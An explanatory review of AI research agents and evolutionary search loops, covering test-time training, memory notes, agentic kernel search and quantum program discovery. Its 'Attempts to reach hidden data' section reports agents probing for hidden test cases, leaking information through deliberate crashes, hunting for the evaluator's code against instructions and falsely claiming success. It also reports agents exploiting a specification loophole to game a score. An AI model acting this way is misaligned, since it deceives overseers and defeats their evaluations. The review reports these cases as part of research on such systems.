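Kirgis and colleagues then tested agents on questions that had no such score. They took a central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. An agent worked on each question for six days and wrote a paper. The original authors, who had already spent months on the same question, graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

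One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its earlier data. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had $3,000 for model calls, a separate GPU budget, and internet access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. This was better than expected. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question about it beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

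The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. They found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents abandoned these ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this inference "a huge leap".

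The agents also managed their projects badly. Both spent less than half of their budget for model calls, ignored instructions about how long to explore, and exceeded the page limit. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of trying a different approach.

GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, had similar problems when given the same question about tables. It spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out different hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly. It did find and use a dataset with a real change in the data, which the first agent had hardly done.

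Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Some members of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study. But they describe the failures in enough detail that bias alone is unlikely to explain both rejections.

### What the rejections mean for search loops

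Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that ran their own projects, so their results provide little direct evidence about a system like AlphaEvolve. A fixed loop doesn't forget its instructions or stop early because a draft seems finished. But someone would have had to turn either question into a score before the loop could start on it.

An automatic evaluator could partly score the question about tables. It could change the data in known ways, then measure how often a detector finds the changes and how often it raises a false alarm. This would give a graded score that a loop could use to compare thousands of detectors. The score would share a weakness with the first agent's experiments, which relied mainly on artificial changes. The winning detector might recognise those changes and miss the ones that occur in practice, so someone would have to decide which changes are realistic before the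 search began.

The question about personas is harder to score because the aim is to understand something. The agent created numerical measures for its experiments, but the human review called one weak and potentially circular. The agent's own AI reviewer asked how a fixed list of words could measure wordiness when it might be detecting the topic instead. A search loop would have raised such a score without checking whether it was valid.

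An AI reviewer could in principle act as the evaluator by grading whole papers. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable one could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. The agents' internal reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But both papers were poor, so a program that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts, and the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would recognise a good paper.

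The reviewers also disagreed. One external tool recommended accepting early drafts that the others criticised heavily, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight. A loop that used that tool as its evaluator would have kept those drafts as successes.

Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions like these and how much consists of improving well-specified scores. They also point out that AI could speed up AI research without fully automating the open-ended part.

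## Does training the model during the search beat leaving it frozen?

A frozen model can learn from the search only through its prompt, which contains a tiny part of what the loop has tried. Training the model during the search changes its weights, which affect every later proposal whatever the prompt contains. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) compares a frozen model to a student who keeps guessing at an assignment but never absorbs the ideas behind it.

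Training also has drawbacks. It requires access to the weights, which companies don't provide for most of the strongest models, and it uses more compute per proposal. Some of the search's progress also ends up in the weights, where an operator can't read it or transfer it to a different model. Training is worthwhile only if it improves results more than spending the same money on extra proposals, better prompts or a stronger frozen model.

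### ThetaEvolve: training on every batch of edits

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, added reinforcement learning to the open-source loop OpenEvolve. A run repeats the last three of these steps:

1. **Starting state.** The database begins with one simple program. For packing 26 circles in a square, that program's radii add up to 0.96, while the best known packing reaches about 2.636.
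2. **Proposal.** The loop picks 32 parent programs, and the model writes 16 edits for each. This gives 512 child programs.
3. **Reward.** The evaluator scores every child, and that score is the reward. Failures get a small negative reward, from −0.1 for an invalid packing to −0.4 for a response with no usable edit.
4. **Update.** The training algorithm compares each child with the others from the same parent. It makes the responses behind above-average children more likely and the rest less likely. The loop then continues with the changed model.

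Near a record, almost every real change makes a program worse, so a model could earn a high reward by copying the best program. ThetaEvolve therefore penalises any child program that is equivalent to one already in the database. On some problems all good scores lie in a narrow range, such as 0.90 to 0.96, and ThetaEvolve stretches that range so that training can distinguish between them.

Wang and colleagues tested two small open models on up to four problems, with three runs for each setting. Training greatly improved the results of the weaker model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On circle packing, it averaged 2.35 after 200 steps with training and 2.10 after 600 steps without. The other model, Distill-Qwen3-8B, has 8 billion parameters and came very close to the record either way, averaging 2.63598 after 65 steps with training and 2.63595 after 100 without.

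They also trained a version that was rewarded only for well-formed edits. It did no better than the frozen model, so the full training must have improved the content of the edits as well as their format. They then trained the smaller model on circle packing, froze it again and used it on other problems. On average it did better than the original model, and it often matched models trained directly on those problems.

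The trained model still needed the database of earlier programs. When every proposal started from the same initial program, it did much worse than a frozen model that could build on earlier programs, because a model can only learn from successes it produces.

### TTT-Discover: training for the best attempt

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its average reward, which suits a model that will answer many questions. In a search for a record, the average doesn't matter, and a thousand failures are acceptable if one attempt beats everything before it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues designed their system, TTT-Discover, around this difference.

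For mathematical problems, the search starts from a set of random objects, such as functions made of flat steps. At each of 50 steps, the loop chooses eight earlier solutions, and the model writes 64 responses to each, 512 in total. Each response contains the model's reasoning and a program that builds a new object or improves the chosen one. The reward is the bound that the new object proves, or the inverse of that bound if lower is better, and an invalid object gets 0. The system then updates the model once on the whole batch. To reduce computation, it trains only a small set of added weights.

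For the attempts that start from one solution, the training tries to increase

J = log( average of exp(β · R) )

where R is the reward and β sets how strongly high rewards dominate. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this the entropic objective. In the update, attempt i has the weight

wᵢ = exp(β · Rᵢ) / average of exp(β · R)

and the training makes the attempt more likely if wᵢ − 1 is positive and less likely if it is negative. (A further term discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.) Suppose three attempts earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and β is 2.

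| Reward | Ordinary signal (reward minus average) | exp(β · R) | Weight | Entropic signal (weight minus 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 7.4 | 0.05 | −0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 54.6 | 0.35 | −0.65 |
| 3 | +1 | 403.4 | 2.60 | +1.60 |

Training with the ordinary signal neither encourages nor discourages the middle attempt, while training with the entropic signal discourages it almost as much as the worst attempt and strongly encourages the best. The entropic objective J can also be higher when the average reward is lower. Three attempts with rewards of 0, 1 and 4 give J = 6.9, while three attempts that each earn 2 give J = 4, despite their higher average.

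A fixed β works badly because the gaps between the attempts' rewards shrink as the search goes on. With rewards of 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03, a β of 2 would give the attempts nearly equal weights, and the model would learn almost nothing. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts β for each starting solution so the weights stay about as uneven throughout the search. For these rewards, β would have to rise to 200 to give the same weights as in the table.

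The other new part is the rule for choosing which earlier solution to extend. It adapts a formula from programs that play Go, and gives each stored solution s the value

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the highest reward of any attempt that started from s, or the reward of s itself if the loop hasn't started from it yet. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher. An expansion is one use of a solution as a starting point. T is the total number of expansions so far, n(s) is the number of expansions of s and its descendants, and c sets how much the loop explores.

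Suppose c is 1 and the loop has expanded solution A eight times and solution B never. A has Q = 0.9 and P = 0.6, and B has Q = 0.7 and P = 0.4. A's value is 0.9 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 1.10, and B's is 0.7 + 0.4 × 3/1 = 1.90, so the loop expands B next. If three expansions of B produce nothing better than 0.7, B's value falls to 1.05 while A's rises to 1.13, and the loop returns to A.

### Frozen and trained versions of the same model

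The fairest comparison runs the same loop and model with and without training. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran TTT-Discover's loop without training. The table compares their frozen scores with the trained scores from Yuksekgonul and colleagues. Wang and colleagues provide both scores for Distill-Qwen3-8B, each the best of three runs.

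| Problem | Model | Frozen | Trained | AlphaEvolve | Proposals per run | Cost of trained run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380924 | 25,600 | About $500 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.380957 | 0.380932 | | 25,600 | |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | gpt-oss-120b | 1.50597 | 1.50287 | 1.50317 | 25,600 | About $500 |
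| | Qwen3-8B | 1.50524 | 1.50525 | | 25,600 | |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | gpt-oss-120b | 0.9537 | 0.9591 | 0.9610 | 25,600 | About $500 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.9448 | 0.9472 | | 25,600 | |
| | Distill-Qwen3-8B | 0.9433 | 0.9469 | | 33,280 | |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower) | Distill-Qwen3-8B | 1.5084 | 1.4930 | | 33,280 | |
| Largest determinant of a 29 by 29 matrix of 1s and −1s (higher) | Distill-Qwen3-8B | 0.5733 | 0.5764 | | 33,280 | |
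| Packing 26 circles (higher) | Distill-Qwen3-8B | 2.635983 | 2.635986 | 2.635863 | 33,280 | |

The third inequality has no AlphaEvolve value because Wang and colleagues corrected several errors in its published scoring function, so the scores aren't comparable. They also allowed circles to overlap by up to a millionth, but show that their packings would still beat AlphaEvolve's after shrinking the circles to remove any overlap.

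Training gave a better score in nine of the ten rows and practically tied in the other. That is fairly consistent, but many of the differences are tiny, and other runs without training suggest that luck could explain some of them. Liu and colleagues reran ThetaEvolve's loop with a frozen model and got 0.9474 on the second inequality, slightly better than the 0.9469 reached with training. On Erdős's problem, Yuksekgonul and colleagues got 0.380906 by sampling 25,600 independent programs from gpt-oss-120b. This score is better than both the frozen loop's 0.380945 and AlphaEvolve's record, so beating that record is little evidence that training helps.

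The comparison between the two training systems is also weaker than it looks. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that TTT-Discover with an 8-billion-parameter model beats ThetaEvolve on the first inequality, 1.50525 to 1.50681. But Wang and colleagues say the 1.50681 came from a run without training. ThetaEvolve got its better result, 1.50313, by making small changes to AlphaEvolve's solution, whereas TTT-Discover built its solutions from scratch.

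Kernels provide clearer evidence. Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of TTT-Discover and ran each version on TriMul, an operation from the protein-structure system AlphaFold. They timed each version's best kernel on an NVIDIA H100.

| Version | Best kernel (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Best human entry in a public competition | 1,371 |
| Entropic training, extends earlier solutions | 1,203 |
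| Ordinary training, extends earlier solutions | 1,986 |
| No training, extends earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| Entropic training, always starts afresh | 5,274 |
| No training, always starts afresh | 5,352 |

Extending earlier solutions made the frozen model's best kernel 2.6 times as fast. Adding entropic training made it a further 1.7 times as fast, enough to beat the best human entry. Without earlier solutions to extend, training achieved almost nothing, which agrees with ThetaEvolve's result. Ordinary training barely helped either, so the benefit of training depended on the objective. These are single runs, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could have improved the weaker versions.

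The results were less impressive on the other applications. On a second kernel task, TTT-Discover's kernels were not significantly faster than the best human entry. On a task to remove noise from single-cell measurements, TTT-Discover scored 0.71 on one test dataset, and OpenEvolve scored 0.70 with the same model frozen. OpenEvolve was also at a disadvantage because its long prompts left too little room for the model's responses, so many were cut off.

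### Notes in the prompt instead of new weights

Liu and colleagues ran the frozen model mainly as a baseline for their method, test-time memory evolution, which gives a frozen model better notes on the lessons from the search. GigaEvo's notes on parents and children work in a similar way, but in test-time memory evolution the same model also sorts the notes, merges them and decides where to apply them.

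Every two steps, the model updates two sets of notes. The first contains at most 24 practical guidelines. For example, after a program crashed from passing an unsupported argument to a random-number function, the model wrote down how to avoid the error. The second contains ideas that raised a score. The model compares a successful child with its parent, describes the idea behind the change, and groups it with similar ideas from elsewhere in the search. Before the next batch, it picks an idea that might suit each parent and turns it into a specific instruction. Half of the proposals for that parent follow the instruction, and the other half receive only the guidelines.

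This lets a frozen model use ideas from distant branches without reading all of their code. It beat the trained version's published score in all nine comparisons, across five problems and three models. With gpt-oss-120b, it scored 0.380862 on Erdős's problem, against the trained model's 0.380876 (lower is better), and 0.9608 on the second autocorrelation inequality, against 0.9591 (higher is better). With Distill-Qwen3-8B and the usual 33,280 candidates, it lowered the third inequality's bound from the trained model's 1.4930 to 1.4642.

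It also used much less computation. With Qwen3-8B on the first autocorrelation inequality, a run needed 4.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, compared with 29.5 × 10¹⁸ for training, and took 5.4 hours instead of 11.8, excluding program evaluation time. These figures include the extra model calls for the notes.

This comparison calls for caution because the trained scores come from the original papers rather than from new runs alongside the memory method. Liu and colleagues also ran ThetaEvolve's loop with one random seed, whereas the original used three. The time limits may differ too. Liu and colleagues gave programs 1,000 seconds and list the same limit for TTT-Discover, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues report a limit of ten minutes for the mathematical problems. Many of the gains are again very small.

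One of their own tests also suggests that results vary a lot between runs. When they combined notes with training, Qwen3-8B scored 0.9441 on the second autocorrelation inequality, which is worse than with notes alone (0.9492), training alone (0.9472) or neither (0.9448). The two methods may interfere with each other, but we can't tell from a single run whether that or bad luck explains the result.

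Even with these doubts, the result weakens the case for training. If the trained model's advantage came from carrying lessons from one proposal to the next, a frozen model can apparently get much of that benefit from text. But the tests cover only mathematical constructions, and the clearest gain from training was on a kernel.

### A small trained adviser for a strong frozen model

Another approach is to train a small model to decide what to change and leave the coding to a stronger frozen one. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, called Guidance-TTT. The small model, usually Qwen3-8B, receives a summary of the parent program and its score and proposes a change in ordinary language. The frozen model, GLM-5.2, reads the parent's full code and makes the change. The small model's reward is the evaluator's score for the new program. The objective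 and selection rule are the same kind as in TTT-Discover.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on TriMul and on Polyomino, a task to write a program that packs irregular pieces tightly.

| Setting | Polyomino score (higher is better) | TriMul (microseconds, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained adviser, frozen GLM-5.2 | 91.89 | 1,226 |
| Frozen adviser, frozen GLM-5.2 | 84.85 | 1,257 |
| Trained adviser that also sees a summary of a second parent | 82.12 | 1,167 |
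| Qwen3-8B trained to write whole programs | 41.63 | 9,665 |

Training the adviser helped on both tasks, but changing the prompt had a larger effect, making results worse on Polyomino and better on TriMul. The choice of frozen model mattered at least as much. When Jiang and colleagues replaced GLM-5.2 with gpt-oss-120b and still trained the adviser, the Polyomino score fell to 83.19.

That last Guidance-TTT run cost about $120. TTT-Discover trained gpt-oss-120b itself for about $283 and scored slightly higher, at 83.72. Guidance-TTT cost less partly because it trained a smaller model and partly because it made fewer proposals, 3,840 compared with 25,600.

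A strong frozen model can also perform as well as a trained one. On Jiang and colleagues' hardware, TTT-Discover's published TriMul kernel took 1,262 microseconds, while the kernel from K-Search, which uses frozen GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, took 1,131. Guidance-TTT reached 1,129 with a larger adviser of 14 billion parameters, almost the same as K-Search. Training a weaker model may therefore only make up for not using a stronger one.

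*PACEvolve++* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division for problems where each evaluation is slow. An adviser model with 4 or 8 billion parameters suggests ideas, judges whether they are new and selects one. A frozen Gemini 3.1 Pro then writes the code. In one task, improving a model that recommends videos, testing a candidate can take 20 minutes. At that rate, TTT-Discover's 25,600 proposals could need more than 8,500 hours of evaluation.

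With few candidates per update, the training signal has to make good use of each one. Early in the search, PACEvolve++ compares each reward with the average of its batch. Later it shifts gradually towards crediting a candidate for how much it raises the best score in small groups drawn from the batch. For rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and groups of two, the best candidate adds 2 to its group with the worst and 1 to its group with the middle one. The middle candidate adds 1 to its group with the worst, and the worst adds nothing. Averaged over the three possible groups, their credits are 1, 1/3 and 0. (The system then rescales these credits before using them.)

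Yan and colleagues compared this with the same system without training. On expert placement, one of the Berkeley scheduling problems, both versions reached almost the best possible score, but the trained one needed half as many attempts. On the recommendation task and a task to predict the effects of protein mutations, training led to better final results. The training objectives from ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover did less well in this setting, where batches are small and late candidates have nearly identical scores. These results support training when evaluations are so slow that halving the number of attempts saves more time than the updates take.

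### What the reward covers

All four systems train a model during a search that can last thousands of proposals. None of them rewards the model for the outcome of the whole search, so they don't do the long-horizon training that worries some safety researchers.

| System | What it trains | What the reward covers | Does it include descendants' scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThetaEvolve | The model that writes edits | The score of the child program | No |
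| TTT-Discover | The model that writes programs | The score of the new solution | No |
| Guidance-TTT | The adviser | The score of the program that implements its advice | No |
| PACEvolve++ | The adviser | The score of the program that implements its idea, compared with others in the same batch | No |
| Test-time memory evolution | Nothing | No reward | No |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues say they treat each attempt as a single timestep, but also that reusing a solution "effectively adds extra timesteps" to an attempt. The second statement is true of the search but not of the reward, because TTT-Discover uses each batch for one update as soon as the scores arrive, before any proposal in it has descendants. If a proposal later leads to a record, the training never goes back to reward it.

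PACEvolve++ comes closest to being an exception, because its later signal depends on other candidates in the same batch. A candidate gets credit for standing out when it is evaluated, but the signal doesn't depend on its descendants, so it gets no credit for making a later improvement possible.

One step can still involve a lot of reasoning. Yuksekgonul and colleagues assume an average of 16,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per response in their cost estimate, and the reward applies to the whole response. The model can plan within that response, but it doesn't act, observe the result and act again before receiving the reward.

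Rewarding a proposal for its descendants' scores would encourage different behaviour from a one-step reward. Suppose proposal A scores 5 and produces no better descendants, while proposal B scores 4 but has a child that scores 9. A one-step reward favours A, but a reward that gives B 90% of its child's score, or 8.1, favours B. Over many generations, such a reward could teach the model to accept a worse program now to set up a better one later. That would be long-horizon training, even if every model call still produced only one program.

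Several systems already take a solution's descendants into account, but they use them to steer the search. TTT-Discover does this in a small way, since its selection rule gives each solution a value that depends on its children's best score. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes a predictor that learns from the gains of a program's descendants and helps choose parents. In *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), the potential of a program's descendants also affects how much of the search each line of descent receives. In one run that began with four directions, the least successful direction ended up with 3 of the 45 descendants.

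*Ballad* (2026) applies the idea to the choice between language models. When a new heuristic does well, the system passes a share of the reward back to the models that wrote its ancestors, and the share shrinks with each generation. Models with more credit are then called more often on average. The method also has to limit how far back credit goes, because a small set of models writes thousands of heuristics, and crediting every ancestor would leave all the models with nearly equal credit. *AGAR* (2026) adapts several tools from reinforcement learning to program evolution, including one that passes credit for an outcome back through the steps that led to it.

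Training on whole search histories would be a further step. *CURIO* (2026) describes another search system, SimpleTES. It searches with a frozen model, but its developers have also studied training a model on complete trajectories. Such training would lengthen the horizon if it credited early proposals with the trajectory's final result. A developer could add this to the other systems fairly easily, because a loop can record each program's parent. The main drawbacks would be a longer wait before each update and a noisier signal, since an early proposal's credit would depend on many later proposals that had little to do with it.

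## Do agents that direct their own search do better than a fixed loop?

Training a model during the search can improve its proposals, but ordinary code still chooses which program the model extends and when to score the result. An agent makes some of these choices itself. The best evidence so far suggests that agents do better because they can run their own experiments. There is little evidence that they are better than code at choosing which program to extend.

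### From one edit to a whole project

There are several steps between AlphaEvolve and a fully independent agent. Meta's KernelEvolve lets a model check its kernel before submitting it, but a fixed policy picks the kernel it starts from. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) and *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the model can also read every earlier program and pick the one to extend. Kirgis and colleagues went further and gave agents six days to run a whole research project.

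| Arrangement | What the model decides | What code or people still decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edit per call | What to change in the program it receives | Which program to extend, what to test, what to keep, when to stop | FunSearch, AlphaEvolve |
| Tests before submission | Also what to test, and when a candidate is ready for scoring | Which program to extend, what to keep, when to stop | KernelEvolve |
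| Choice from the whole history | Also which earlier program to extend | How to score candidates, what to keep, the budget | AgenticEvolve, AVO |
| A whole project | Also how to divide the problem and what to work on next | The goal, the final check, the budget | The agents of Kirgis and colleagues |

### Agents that experiment between submissions

AgenticEvolve has three islands, each with an agent that keeps one conversation going throughout the search. The agent edits a program and writes scripts to investigate it, and can run up to ten of them before submitting the program to the evaluator. Ordinary code scores each submission, files it in a MAP-Elites grid and shows the agents good programs from neighbouring islands, which they can use or ignore. When a conversation gets too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary.

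Peng and colleagues compared AgenticEvolve with OpenEvolve and with a version of AgenticEvolve that couldn't run experiments. All three used the same inexpensive models, with five runs per setting. Each AgenticEvolve run made 90 submissions, while OpenEvolve could make up to 180.

One task was online bin packing, with the same kind of items as FunSearch used. The other was scheduling jobs on ten machines as the jobs arrive. The scheduling score is the average lateness relative to a published rule, so the rule scores 1 and lower is better. The agents knew how the researchers had generated the test cases but couldn't see the cases themselves. The table gives the average score, with the cost of model calls per run in brackets.

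| Task | Model | AgenticEvolve | Without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing (% excess bins) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.42 ($1.08) | 5.54 ($0.42) | 5.74 ($3.06) |
| | GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.46 ($4.48) | 6.30 ($0.56) | 5.54 ($0.69) |
| | Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.70 ($3.69) | 5.98 ($0.34) | 6.13 ($1.10) |
| Job scheduling (relative lateness) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.840 ($0.60) | 0.970 ($0.10) | 0.911 ($1.84) |
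| | GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.847 ($1.47) | 0.928 ($0.14) | 0.931 ($0.48) |
| | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.820 ($1.72) | 0.981 ($0.13) | 0.978 ($0.64) |

AgenticEvolve had the best average in every row, and nine of its 12 leads over the other methods were statistically significant. It also kept its lead on new test cases. On the standard OR1 dataset, it used 2.9% to 4.1% more bins than the minimum, compared with 5.3% for FunSearch's rule.

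The version without experiments still had a persistent agent that could read the archive and choose what to extend, but its results never differed significantly from OpenEvolve's. The gain therefore seems to come from the experiments, though five runs per setting may be too few to detect a small difference. Peng and colleagues didn't test a fixed loop that picks the parent program but lets the model run experiments before submitting. Such a loop might achieve much of the gain while keeping the long-running decisions in code.

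One agent's first bin packing submission shows how experiments can help. The agent generated 400 sequences of items and found that 58% of best fit's waste came from gaps of less than 20 units, which no item can fill. It then estimated U(L), the space that a bin with L units left will eventually waste. For gaps below 20, U(L) is simply L. For larger gaps it is only 7 to 11, because later items usually fill most of the space. The new rule puts an item of size s into the bin with the highest value of

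U(L) − U(L − s)

In the earlier example, an item of size 50 can go into a bin with 60 units left or one with 90. If U is 9 for all gaps of 20 or more, the first bin scores 9 − 10 = −1 and the second scores 9 − 9 = 0, so the agent's rule chooses the second, as FunSearch's did. The agent submitted its rule after tuning it on the sequences it had generated. That one submission reduced the excess from 6.55% to 5.39%.

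Experiments can make a search much more expensive. With GLM on bin packing, AgenticEvolve cost over six times as much as OpenEvolve, but the two did about equally well when given the same budget. With DeepSeek, AgenticEvolve was cheaper and better. Without tools, DeepSeek reasoned at great length, writing 15,000 to 27,000 tokens per OpenEvolve request, versus about 1,000 per AgenticEvolve request.

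On five of the six combinations of task and model, AgenticEvolve matched OpenEvolve's final quality within 20 formal evaluations. That count doesn't include the agent's own experiments, which were quick on these tasks. If each evaluation meant training a neural network for 100 hours, the agent would have to experiment on a smaller test, which could mislead it as any proxy can.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether the agents could recover 12 known equations from data. AgenticEvolve found the right structure for 11, the version without experiments for six, and LLM-SR, a loop that writes one program per call, for three. The model calls cost a total of $6.54, $12.12 and $111.34, respectively. These are single runs, and the agents with experiments could score candidates on the training data before submitting them.

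### Attempts to reach hidden data

Peng and colleagues ran the agents' code without an operating-system sandbox, so they had to check afterwards whether any agent had reached the hidden test cases or the evaluator. They searched the records for suspicious code and reviewed each match by hand. They found attempts, but no successful access in the reported runs.

- Three AgenticEvolve experiments tried to reconstruct the hidden cases from the scores. All three failed, although one agent claimed success.
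- Two agents in the version without experiments made their programs crash on purpose to get information back through the error messages. One of them had simulated about 150 packing rules and put their ranking in the message, so it had in effect built its own experiment tool.
- In the equation task, an error message revealed where the evaluator was stored. An agent searched the machine for its source code and tried to load it, against its instructions. Neither attempt worked.

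In an earlier run, a candidate program had used another error message to find training data it wasn't supposed to use. The researchers restricted the messages and repeated the affected runs. Programs from a fixed loop can exploit evaluators too, but a model that writes one program per call has less opportunity to investigate a flaw over several steps.

### NVIDIA's agent for attention kernels

In AVO ("agentic variation operators"), Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA replaced the mutation step of an evolutionary algorithm with an agent that produces the new candidates. The agent studies earlier kernels, reads the chip's documentation, edits the code, measures its speed and repairs errors. It can repeat these steps many times before it commits a new version, which the system keeps only if it is correct and at least as fast as the best one so far.

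The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and worked for seven days on attention kernels for NVIDIA's B200 chip. It explored more than 500 ideas and committed 40 versions. In causal attention, where each word is related only to itself and earlier words, the new kernel was 0.4% to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's cuDNN library and 5.0% to 10.5% faster than the open-source FlashAttention-4, both written by experts. Without that restriction, it was about 2% faster than cuDNN on long texts and no faster on short ones.

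These gains are small, but experts had spent months on both baselines. The agent did have FlashAttention-4's source code to learn from, though. It then adapted its kernel to a related kind of attention in about 30 minutes, with gains of up to 7.0% over cuDNN.

The largest improvement that Chen and colleagues analysed changed how the kernel rescales its earlier results when a running maximum rises. Version 19 checked whether rescaling was necessary, which made groups of threads wait for one another. Version 20 skips the check and always multiplies, by 1 if nothing needs to change. The extra multiplications take less time than the waiting did, and average speed on non-causal attention rose by 8.1%.

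Chen and colleagues also compared AVO with K-Search, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on three FlashInfer kernels. With about 11 hours per kernel on one GPU, AVO's kernels were 22% to 39% faster than those from K-Search, the best of the fixed loops. AVO's kernels were faster than the experts' kernels on 60.4% of the workloads for one operation and 10.5% for another.

They attribute this lead to the agent itself, but the comparison doesn't establish that. They matched running time but not spending on model calls, and they don't name the model that the fixed loops used. If that model was weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, this could explain part of the difference.

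AVO also worked better with a supervising mechanism that detects when the agent is stuck or repeating itself, reviews the whole search and suggests new directions. On one task, the best kernel from a 24-hour search took 18.4 microseconds with this mechanism and 34.6 without it. When eight agents exchanged their kernels every four hours, the best one took 4% to 13% less time than the best from eight agents working separately. Agents can therefore benefit from some of the population structure that a fixed loop provides.

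### Teams of agents for quantum algorithms

Quantum algorithms for large scientific problems are hard to evaluate because no existing computer can run them. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) evaluated them by mathematical proof instead. They wrote a Lean specification of what each program must do and how to count the computational resources it uses. Teams of Gemini 4 agents then had to supply the program and prove that it works and uses no more resources than they claimed. A separate verifier rejected any submission that changed the specification or added assumptions.

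For most of the tasks, the score is the number of error-corrected qubits (the units of memory in a quantum computer) multiplied by the number of T gates, a type of operation that takes many resources to run reliably. Lower is better, and a program with 100 qubits and 3,698 T gates scores about 370,000. The score is exact and reflects small improvements, so it would also suit a fixed loop.

The researchers let the teams choose how to work and gave them no hints during the search. Some teams had a single agent, while others divided the work among specialists. The teams shared verified programs and notes on failed ideas through a wiki, and discussed unproven ideas at the conferences held every four hours.

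| Task | Cost of best earlier program | Cost of agents' program | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine, a routine for loading data | more than 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | more than 290 times |
| How nuclear fusion fuel absorbs energy | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| Dynamics of a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Energies of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

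For the fusion problem, the old program had to allow for impossible states, such as many electrons at the same point. The agents' program uses the physical rule that at most two electrons can share a point. This cut the number of steps by a factor of 12.8, but each step needed 1.42 times as many T gates. The program also cut the number of qubits by a factor of 1.30, from 5,650 to 4,338. Together these changes account for almost all of the reduction (12.8 / 1.42 × 1.30 = 11.7).

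Most of the improvement in the arcsine result came without formal proof. The agents first searched a restricted class of programs that an ordinary computer can test in seconds, which reduced the cost to 4.15 × 10⁵, about 1/260 of the baseline. Formal proof then allowed them to use other operations, which reduced the cost by a further 11%. A fixed search loop could have used the same quick test.

Shirobokov and colleagues traced where the ideas behind the three scientific programs came from. On average, 61% of the improvement came from within a team, 24% from conferences and 15% from the wiki. These figures show that the teams used one another's ideas, but not how much worse they would have done without conferences.

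AlphaEvolve is a predecessor of this system, not a component. Shirobokov and colleagues contrast their method with AlphaEvolve, which they cite as an example of a "single search loop". Shirobokov also worked on AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind (2026) credits AlphaEvolve with earlier quantum circuits for the company's Willow processor that had a tenth of the error of previous ones.

Despite the proofs, some agents found a loophole in how a specification counted one type of gate. It let them improve their score without improving the program, and the researchers had to revise the specification. Infobae notes that the results are Google's own figures, but outsiders can check the proofs because Google has published the specifications and solutions. The main comparisons are with earlier published programs, so they don't show whether agents did better than a fixed loop would have with the same model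 and specification.

### Open mathematics without an evolutionary loop

General models can now also solve some open mathematical problems without a program database or a selection rule. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, built a benchmark from 68 open conjectures associated with Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures for their difficulty and interest.

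In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the model works as an agent that can run code, delegate work to other agents and search an offline library of mathematics papers. It gets one attempt at each problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours, and has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom report that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

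By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the problems, many of them through a single OpenAI release. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released.

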